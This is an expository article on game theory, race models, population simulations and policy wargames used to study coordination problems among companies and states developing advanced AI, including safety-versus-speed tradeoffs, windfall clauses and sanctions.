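# Games and Simulations of Coordination Problems in AI Development

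## Coordination problems and the kinds of game used to study them

In a coordination problem, all parties would do better by acting together, but each has a reason or fear that discourages it from doing so. In AI development, the parties are mostly the companies and states that build advanced systems. They could slow down together, for instance by testing a model for longer before release or by delaying a more capable one until safety work has caught up. Researchers and policy institutes study such problems with games, which range from short mathematical models to large role-playing exercises in which people act as presidents and chief executives.

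In the simplest case, two developers would both prefer to go slowly because they think hurried work is dangerous. But each fears that if it slows down, the other will not, and will finish first. So both may hurry and end up in a race that neither wanted. People inside the industry also worry about the pace of development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems) issued a statement titled *Pacing the frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

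### Three two-player games

To turn this story into a game, a theorist lists each player's possible choices and gives each player a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how good the outcome is for that player. Here each developer can hold back or race, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may still be bad for every player.

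The table gives one developer's payoffs in three standard games. The other developer faces the same numbers.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Equilibria** | Both race | Both hold back; both race | One races and the other holds back (either way round) |

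In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not solve this, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Changing the payoffs would help, for example by adding a penalty of more than 2 for racing while the other holds back.

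The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. If its rival holds back, a developer scores 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, the developer scores 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Cooperation fails when a developer is not confident enough that its rival will hold back. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, its average score is 4*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Credible information about the rival's plans could be enough to stop it.

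In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. In the AI version, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If the rival holds back, racing yields a payoff of 4 and holding back yields 3. If the rival races, holding back yields 2 and racing yields 0. In equilibrium, one developer races and the other holds back, and each would like to be the one that races. Each therefore has a reason to look as if it cannot stop, perhaps by announcing a launch date or spending money it cannot recover. Cooperation fails when both do this and neither backs down in time.

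The stag hunt and chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which each developer randomizes independently, holding back with probability 2/3. In chicken, the developers therefore collide with probability 1/9.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI-risk scenarios built on such games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. One prisoner's dilemma scenario makes the reader a defence minister negotiating with a rival state over autonomous weapons. If both states sign a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limit, but if both accelerate, the result is a costly and dangerous arms race.

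The same subject can be modelled as different games, depending on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it. It objects that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that supporters may overestimate the prize, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. These objections would lower the payoff of 5 for racing alone in the table above. If that payoff falls below 3 but stays above 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. The paper also warns readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not the particular numbers. The order is enough to determine the equilibria in the table, though the two-thirds threshold depends on the numbers themselves.

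Some races are not coordination problems. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round gives each player a payoff of 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both play safe. Taken by itself, this round is a Deadlock game, in which the players prefer racing together to holding back together, so they lose nothing by failing to cooperate. The dilemma comes from another rule, under which unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. If that risk is high enough, two players who always play safe finish ahead of two who never do. The experimenters set the size of the risk, so they also determined whether their subjects faced a dilemma.

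### The families of tool

Two-by-two games leave out time, uncertainty about the technology, and everyone except the two players. Researchers have built larger tools that include some of these. A race model is a mathematical model in which developers trade safety for speed to finish first. In a population simulation, a computer tracks many artificial developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. In a laboratory experiment, people play a simple race game and researchers record their choices.

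The other tools give players a situation to act in. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In a role-play game, players pursue the goals of a company or a government over several turns, and their moves change what happens next. A megagame is a role-play game with dozens of players in many teams. In the newest kind of game, language models replace the human players.

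| Tool | Fixed in advance | What players may invent | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | Choices, payoffs, how speed creates danger | Nothing | Equilibria, and how they move when a number changes |
| Population simulation | Strategies, payoffs, the rule for copying | Nothing | The share of developers using each strategy over time |
| Laboratory experiment | Choices, payoffs, number of rounds or stopping rule | Only their pattern of choices | How often people choose each option under each condition |
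| Tabletop exercise | Scenario, roles, timetable | Responses and arguments | Decisions, reasons, gaps in existing plans |
| Role-play game | Roles, starting resources, some rules | Policies, deals, threats, deceptions | A history of each run, and patterns across runs |
| Megagame | Teams, channels between them, some rules | The same, plus coalitions and side plots | Many linked histories |
| Simulation with language models | Instructions, payoffs or scenario, permitted moves | From a single choice to free text | Large numbers of runs that researchers can count |

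The last family can fall at either end of the range. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a two-player race. The designers fix the progress each move brings, the prize and the chance that the race ends after a given round, so a model chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe".

In most games with human players, a facilitator has to decide what the players' actions lead to, a task game designers call adjudication. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this task grows with the size of the game. In a short decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a prompt and often nothing needs adjudicating. One facilitator can usually manage a tabletop exercise, sometimes with a matrix that weighs an action against the resources behind it. A full-scale wargame may run for days,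 need a separate group of adjudicators (a "white cell") and take from months to more than a year to plan. At the upper end, a chronology by CNA (2024), an American defence research organisation, includes one of its own games in which 275 participants spent over seven hours on a basketball court responding to a terrorist scenario.

Giving players more freedom has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) reports the criticisms that free-form games cannot be repeated and that rigid games normally keep players from exploring options the designer did not include. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the gaming centre at the research institute RAND, describes a similar tradeoff in the classroom. Students can play through a prisoner's dilemma in 10 to 15 minutes, but in a world designed entirely by the instructor. In an open role-play, they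 bring in far more of their own knowledge, but also their own mistakes, which the game may reinforce.

RAND had split over this choice in the 1950s, as political gaming took shape there. Military planners elsewhere had already included politics in their war games. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) mentions Japanese "table-top maneuvers" that rehearsed the attack on the United States in the summer of 1941. RAND's mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" with strict rules, in which the players jointly ran nineteen countries with five-commodity economies. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb at, for example, 50 per cent of a country's capital and 30 per cent of its population. The social scientists thought this ridiculous and made a rival "Cold War Game", in which players acted for governments and relied on their knowledge of each country's history and politics. According to *Moral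 Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, players of the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times, once with hydrogen bombs among the opening moves, while players of the social scientists' game never did. The study attributes this to the second game's realism, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. That is plausible, but the games differed in many ways, and the study acknowledges that it is uncertain why the mathematicians were so ready to use the bomb. The free form spread. Bloomfield reports that RAND's gamers gave up numerical payoffs as an oversimplification, and that their format went on to the State Department and to MIT, where he helped stage a three-day game in 1958 about a coup in Poland.

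### What the games are for

A game that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Bartels (2020), as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, divides the games that inform policy into four types.

System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. A designer might bring together chip specialists, diplomats and AI researchers and note where their views of an AI race differ. The game produces a better understanding of the problem, but the quality of that understanding depends on the experts who take part.

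Alternative conditions games change something about the setting and compare what players decide. For example, researchers could run the same AI race with and without inspectors in the laboratories. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, ran a wargame with military audiences to see how drones affect escalation. He found that using drones in place of crewed aircraft and other manned forces could make escalation milder, according to Hanfling's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT*. These comparisons need several runs under each condition, because one forceful player may determine the outcome of a single run.

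Innovation games are used to find options that nobody has yet proposed, such as a new form of agreement between rival laboratories. The famous precedent is the series of games at the US Naval War College between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific war. Bartels points out that the new ideas in such programmes came from playing many times over several years, changing the scenario, roles and rules, and having a permanent staff study the results between games. A single afternoon's exercise on AI is unlikely to produce new ideas of this kind.

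Evaluation games judge what participants do against a standard set beforehand. A team playing a government might have to discover the theft of an AI model, warn its allies and secure the remaining copies within a given time. The verdict depends on the standard, so the organisers have to justify the standard as well as the game.

Teaching is a fifth purpose, and teaching games are judged by what their players learn. RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) uses games about epidemics to distinguish teaching games from analytical ones. Dark Winter, which RAND counts as analytical, exposed a shortage of vaccines and the difficulty of coordinating a response across levels of government. Clade X and Event 201 were meant to educate senior leaders. Many games do some of both. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about an AI race, is primarily a teaching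 game, though its designers also use it to explore possible futures.

The case for using games was strongest in teaching from early on. Bloomfield wrote in 1959 that many of those involved saw the clearest successes in teaching, and called the value of games for research and planning "considerably more controversial". Goldhamer and Speier, who had helped to create the social scientists' game at RAND, went somewhat further in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), claiming that a game could also test a strategy before real events did and show where further research was needed.

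Bloomfield trusted games least as a way to predict events, although he could point to some striking successes. In 1958, students in an MIT game anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move that the umpires had found hard to believe. But he didn't report how many of the players' moves never happened in reality, so readers can't tell whether the successes came from foresight or luck.

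## A one-shot race: how rivalry lowers safety

Race models are the most abstract of these tools because nobody plays them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines which features of a race to build the first powerful AI make a disaster more likely. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI development build on its model.

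### The rules

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding one, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

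A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

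States can have high enmity without hating each other if losing the race would badly harm the loser's security. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) make this point in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which generalises the model.

All teams choose once, at the same time. They cannot make agreements, inspect each other or change their minds.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

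Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Only the top two then matter. The leader is ahead by a gap *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its payoff would be its chance of avoiding disaster, also just under *s* − *D*. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. So the runner-up holds back if

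*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula and justify it briefly by saying that, at that level of safety, the runner-up's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach it as a limiting case of their own model, and also work out the runner-up's safety, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2, which makes their scores equal, and the leader wins the tie. The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium, but the leader keeps its safety down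 because it would lose if it were any more careful.

This is a coordination problem in the sense used here. The leader and the runner-up would both do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, because it is more capable, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But if only the leader moved to full safety, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.8 and get more than the 0.5 it would get if the leader won.

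At an enmity of 1, however, the runner-up gets 0 whether the teams race or take full precautions, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. If µ is also 1, two teams that do not yet know their capabilities would both gain from one, because each expects 0.25 from racing and 0.5 from an agreement on full safety. In this model, very hostile teams can only agree before they find out who is ahead.

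### More teams, and more weight on skill

The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. While µ is no greater than *e*, the overall chance of disaster with public capabilities is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams face a 67 per cent chance of disaster and five teams face 83 per cent.

The maximum capability µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, the best possible team is only 0.1 ahead of the worst, while any team can gain ten times as much by dropping all its precautions. As µ approaches 0, so does equilibrium safety. A larger µ makes the race safer. With two teams at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when µ is 1, 42 per cent when it is 2 and 23 per cent when it is 4. No one can measure µ or *e* directly for a real company, so the direction of these changes is more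 informative than their size.

Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour lines of research where cutting corners brings little advantage. They are more hopeful about lowering enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or common aims, and about reducing the number of teams through mergers.

### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

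Armstrong and colleagues compare the condition in which capabilities are public with two others. In the private condition, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

With no information, teams do not know even their own capability, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/*n* chance. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

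The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Teams with no information are safest in every row. A team that doesn't know where it stands may already be ahead, in which case cutting corners would only endanger a win it would have had anyway. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones know they are probably behind and take risks to catch up. When every team knows every team's capability, close rivals learn that they are close, and both cut safety.

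Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge when skill matters a lot. In the private condition, a risky team wins only if all the others are weak too, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ to the power *n*. In the public condition, the risk arises whenever the runner-up is close behind the leader, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. At an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the private risk to a quarter but the public risk only to a little over half.

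The order reverses when both µ and enmity are low, as in the fourth row. A team that knows only its own capability then cuts corners on safety however capable it is, whereas with public knowledge a clear leader can see that it can be careful without losing the race. For two teams at an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches about 1.7.

The private condition also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. At a µ of 4, the same change lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

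This is hard to turn into advice. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information condition, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, describes the firms of 2026 as having deployed systems that are public and internal ones that are often private. Teams cannot easily unlearn what they know, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. The danger of information also depends on the teams choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when firms can watch and respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

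### A promise to share the prize

A windfall clause is a promise developers make in advance to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly on grounds of equity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

In their version, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than profits of their own. Bova and colleagues call the difference donation enmity, written here as *d*. At 0, a firm likes the donations as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster. Since winner and losers now have the donated part in common, there is less to fight over, and enmity falls from *e* to

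*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

The rest of the model is unchanged. Suppose *d* is 0.4 and the leader, as before, has a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, its safety and payoff are both 0.4. If the firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.31, safety rises to 0.64 and the leader's payoff rises to 0.51, even after the donation. A pledge of 71 per cent brings full safety and a payoff of 0.71. Any larger pledge would reduce the leader's payoff without making it safer.

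In the main example of Bova and colleagues, with two firms, µ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, firms that do not yet know their capabilities gain from signing even a pledge to donate the whole prize, if *d* is at most about 0.4. That limit rises as more firms, higher enmity or a lower µ make the race more dangerous. With enough firms in the race, they would sign even if they would rather let a rival keep the profits than see them donated.

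Firms that already know their positions often have a stronger reason to sign. A suitable clause then exists whenever *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause, so any *d* up to 0.5 is low enough. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe, because it gains nothing by signing and usually ends up worse off.

Bova and colleagues conclude that an early pledge is credible because firms would rarely want to drop it after learning who is ahead. But this covers only the period before someone wins, since the winner in the model donates automatically and never has to decide whether to pay. They acknowledge the concern, which O'Keefe and colleagues had also raised, that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block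 it.

The size of the benefit comes largely from the formula *D*/*e*, under which halving enmity doubles the leader's safety until it reaches 1. Bova and colleagues attribute the appeal of large pledges to how strongly safety responds to enmity in this model. Real firms have less reason to sign if their safety spending responds less.

### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in a model of two states. They add a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead wins. When decisiveness is very high, their model matches the original. When it is low, the weaker state may win by luck, and cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chances.

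Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so the return on extra effort was uncertain. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require. Spending then rose sharply, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they infer it from how confident people sounded at the time.

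Luck changes the finding about information. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, leaders and runners-up who know they are close can be more careful, because a small lead no longer settles the race. Having no information is at least as safe as private knowledge throughout. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn about hype, because states that wrongly believe progress is rapid and certain may take risks for an advantage that doesn't exist.

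They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state benefits less from its own caution, so both are less cautious.

### Worse disasters and the option of a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, replaces the sliding scale of safety with two options. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the state wins, and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1.

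When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and luck matters little, the formulas imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, there is one equilibrium where both race and another where both pause, so the game is a stag hunt and the outcome depends on trust. If one state is well ahead, there can also be an equilibrium in which it pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

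The larger cost of disaster, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, changes less than it seems to, because only the relative size of the payoffs matters. Making a disaster worse therefore has the same effect as lowering enmity. In a winner-takes-all race, a cost of *C* corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*), so the two thresholds are enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10, both within the original model's range. The all-or-nothing choice of safety matters more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states also face luck but can choose any level of safety, and there is only one equilibrium when capabilities are public.

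The "pause" is also more attractive than a real moratorium might be, because if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, with no risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they do not show that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

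*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about severe disasters, that a greater risk does nothing to deter the race. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the harm does not cancel out, because a state that pauses makes a disaster less likely. The models differ on whether one side's restraint reduces the danger or only lets the other side go first.

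### Limited budgets and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As in the original model with public capabilities, more firms mean more danger, because when a fixed pool of resources is split among more competitors, more of it goes into speed. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

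The critical number also affects policy on computing power and other inputs. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development. In a market with few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting resources in such a market could therefore make the outcome less safe. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off.

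### When the gap matters differently

Armstrong and colleagues find that a larger lead makes a race with public capabilities safer, but this does not hold in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues (2021) in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a state that is behind holds off on deployment until it catches up, provided that it is weak or the rivalry is moderate.

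*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes a more basic change by letting two firms adjust their speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is high enough, both firms racing at full speed regardless of what has happened so far is no longer an equilibrium.

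## Repeated races, in theory and with human players

Teams in the one-shot race set their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his co-authors then added sanctions, rewards, pledges and networks to the model. He and Elias Fernández Domingos later paid people to play a version of it.

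### The rules

In each round, both developers choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe work costs *c* and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps (*s* > 1). The developers also sell products in each round and split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The table shows what a developer earns in one round, with figures for *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1.5.

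| Developer's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

The human experiment uses the same four figures, as does the version that language models play in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

Unsafe work earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, and is also faster. The first developer to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, and two that finish together share it. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability *r* of losing everything it has earned in a disaster, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that risk. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it.

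Han and colleagues also include a simple form of monitoring. In each round, an unsafe developer may be caught and earn nothing from the market. When the prize is large, monitoring makes almost no difference, because the developer keeps its progress and its chance of winning. It would matter more if the penalty also set the developer back in the race.

### How strategies spread

Han and colleagues use a population (or evolutionary) simulation of 100 developers who race in pairs, without assuming that the developers work out their best choice. Some always choose Safe, and some always choose Unsafe. Conditional developers start with Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

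Every so often, one developer compares its average earnings with another's. If the other earns *d* more, the developer copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β*d*))

The number β determines how strongly earnings influence copying. At 0, a developer copies another with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever either earns. At 0.1, which Han and colleagues use in their main examples, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, and one that earns 50 more with a probability of 99 per cent. Occasionally a developer switches to a random strategy, so new strategies can enter the population. The simulation calculates the share of time that the population spends using each strategy.

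Copying higher-earning developers can leave everyone worse off. Developers switch to Unsafe because unsafe developers are earning more than safe ones, even if they will all earn less once everyone has switched.

### When unsafe work spreads against everyone's interest

In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race is 100 steps long. Han and colleagues measure average earnings per round. Two safe developers finish after 100 rounds and share the prize, so each earns 50 per round from it, plus 1 from the market. Two unsafe developers finish after about 67 rounds, so each earns 75 per round from the prize, plus 2 from the market. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market, while the safe one gets 0.6. Han and colleagues then multiply each unsafe developer's earnings by 1 − *r*, the chance of avoiding disaster.

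The market income is so small that the derivation can ignore it. Taking *B*/*W* as the unit, a developer earns:

- 1/2 if both are safe
- *s*(1 − *r*)/2 if both are unsafe
- *s*(1 − *r*) if it is unsafe and its rival is safe
- 0 if it is safe and its rival is unsafe

Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 is greater than *s*(1 − *r*)/2, which simplifies to

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

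To see which strategy copying favours, suppose that half the population uses each. A safe developer then earns the average of 1/2 and 0, and an unsafe one earns the average of *s*(1 − *r*) and *s*(1 − *r*)/2. Safe does better when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it does better than the other against an even mix of the two. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it.

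Between the two limits, Unsafe spreads even though all the developers would earn more if they were all safe. At *s* = 1.5, Han and colleagues put these limits at disaster risks of 33 per cent and 78 per cent. Including the market income raises the lower limit only to 34 per cent. Their simulations match these limits, as Unsafe takes over at a risk of 60 per cent and the safe and conditional strategies take over at 90 per cent.

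| Disaster risk | Earnings per round if all are safe | Earnings per round if all are unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 69 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | Safe |

The zone covers two standard two-player games. Up to a risk of about 67 per cent, a developer with a safe rival earns more by being unsafe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, it is a stag hunt, because safe work is the best response to a safe rival. But until the risk reaches 78 per cent, copying favours Safe only if more than half of the population already uses it. Trust between developers could therefore solve the problem only in the upper part of the zone.

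The conditional strategy, which helps sustain cooperation in many repeated games, does not change these limits. A developer that opens with Unsafe gains a lead, and a rival that then copies it moves at the same speed and never catches up.

More competitors make the zone larger. With five teams, its upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. The lower limit stays at 33 per cent.

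### Why regulation can do harm

Below the zone, developers earn more when all of them take risks. At a disaster risk of 10 per cent, a rule that made everyone work safely would cut average earnings from 69 to 51. Above the zone, safe work spreads without a rule. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should intervene only inside the zone. To do so, regulators must know both the risk and how much speed developers gain by ignoring it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such facts about a new technology are hard to establish before people use it widely.

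This conclusion depends on how the model defines "social welfare", which is the developers' average payoff and excludes harm to users or the public. With *s* at 1.5, a 30 per cent risk of disaster falls in what Han and colleagues call the "innovation zone", where unsafe work is the better outcome by this measure.

It also depends on measuring earnings per round, which makes the same prize worth more if it arrives sooner. If developers cared only about their total earnings from the race, two unsafe developers would gain almost nothing by finishing early. With the same figures, the zone would then run from a risk of less than 1 per cent to about 66 per cent, leaving almost none of the innovation zone.

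A very long race can reverse the advice. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and most income comes from the market. Han and colleagues' formulas then imply that, without monitoring, the conditional strategy spreads against Unsafe whenever the risk is above 25 per cent, but developers earn more when all are safe only if the risk is above 50 per cent. Between those figures, developers are more careful than is good for their earnings, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking. Again, this makes sense only if nobody else bears the risk.

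The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that models of AI development mostly assume a winner-takes-all race. It notes that institutions and markets can also favour cooperation, for example through shared safety benchmarks and joint testing.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers change their rivals' speed. A punisher slows down a rival that has worked unsafely, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do so.

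Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If it reduces each developer's speed by 0.75, the unsafe developer falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the punisher from 1 to 0.25. The unsafe developer still wins, but it takes twice as long, so the prize is worth less per round. Under Han and colleagues' formula, this lowers the upper limit of the zone from 78 to about 67 per cent. If punishment stops both developers, it removes the zone.

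Punishment can deter too much risk-taking when it slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 away from an unsafe rival, the punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Punishers therefore spread even where the risk is low and developers would earn more by taking it. Rewards do not have this effect. Rewarders remain rare because they always earn less than safe developers who accept rewards without giving any, but they can still help safe work recover after Unsafe has taken over. Inside the zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

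With a pledge, no one has to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can agree before a race to work safely throughout. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that refuse to sign are not punished for working unsafely, but when one refuses, a developer that wanted an agreement works unsafely too.

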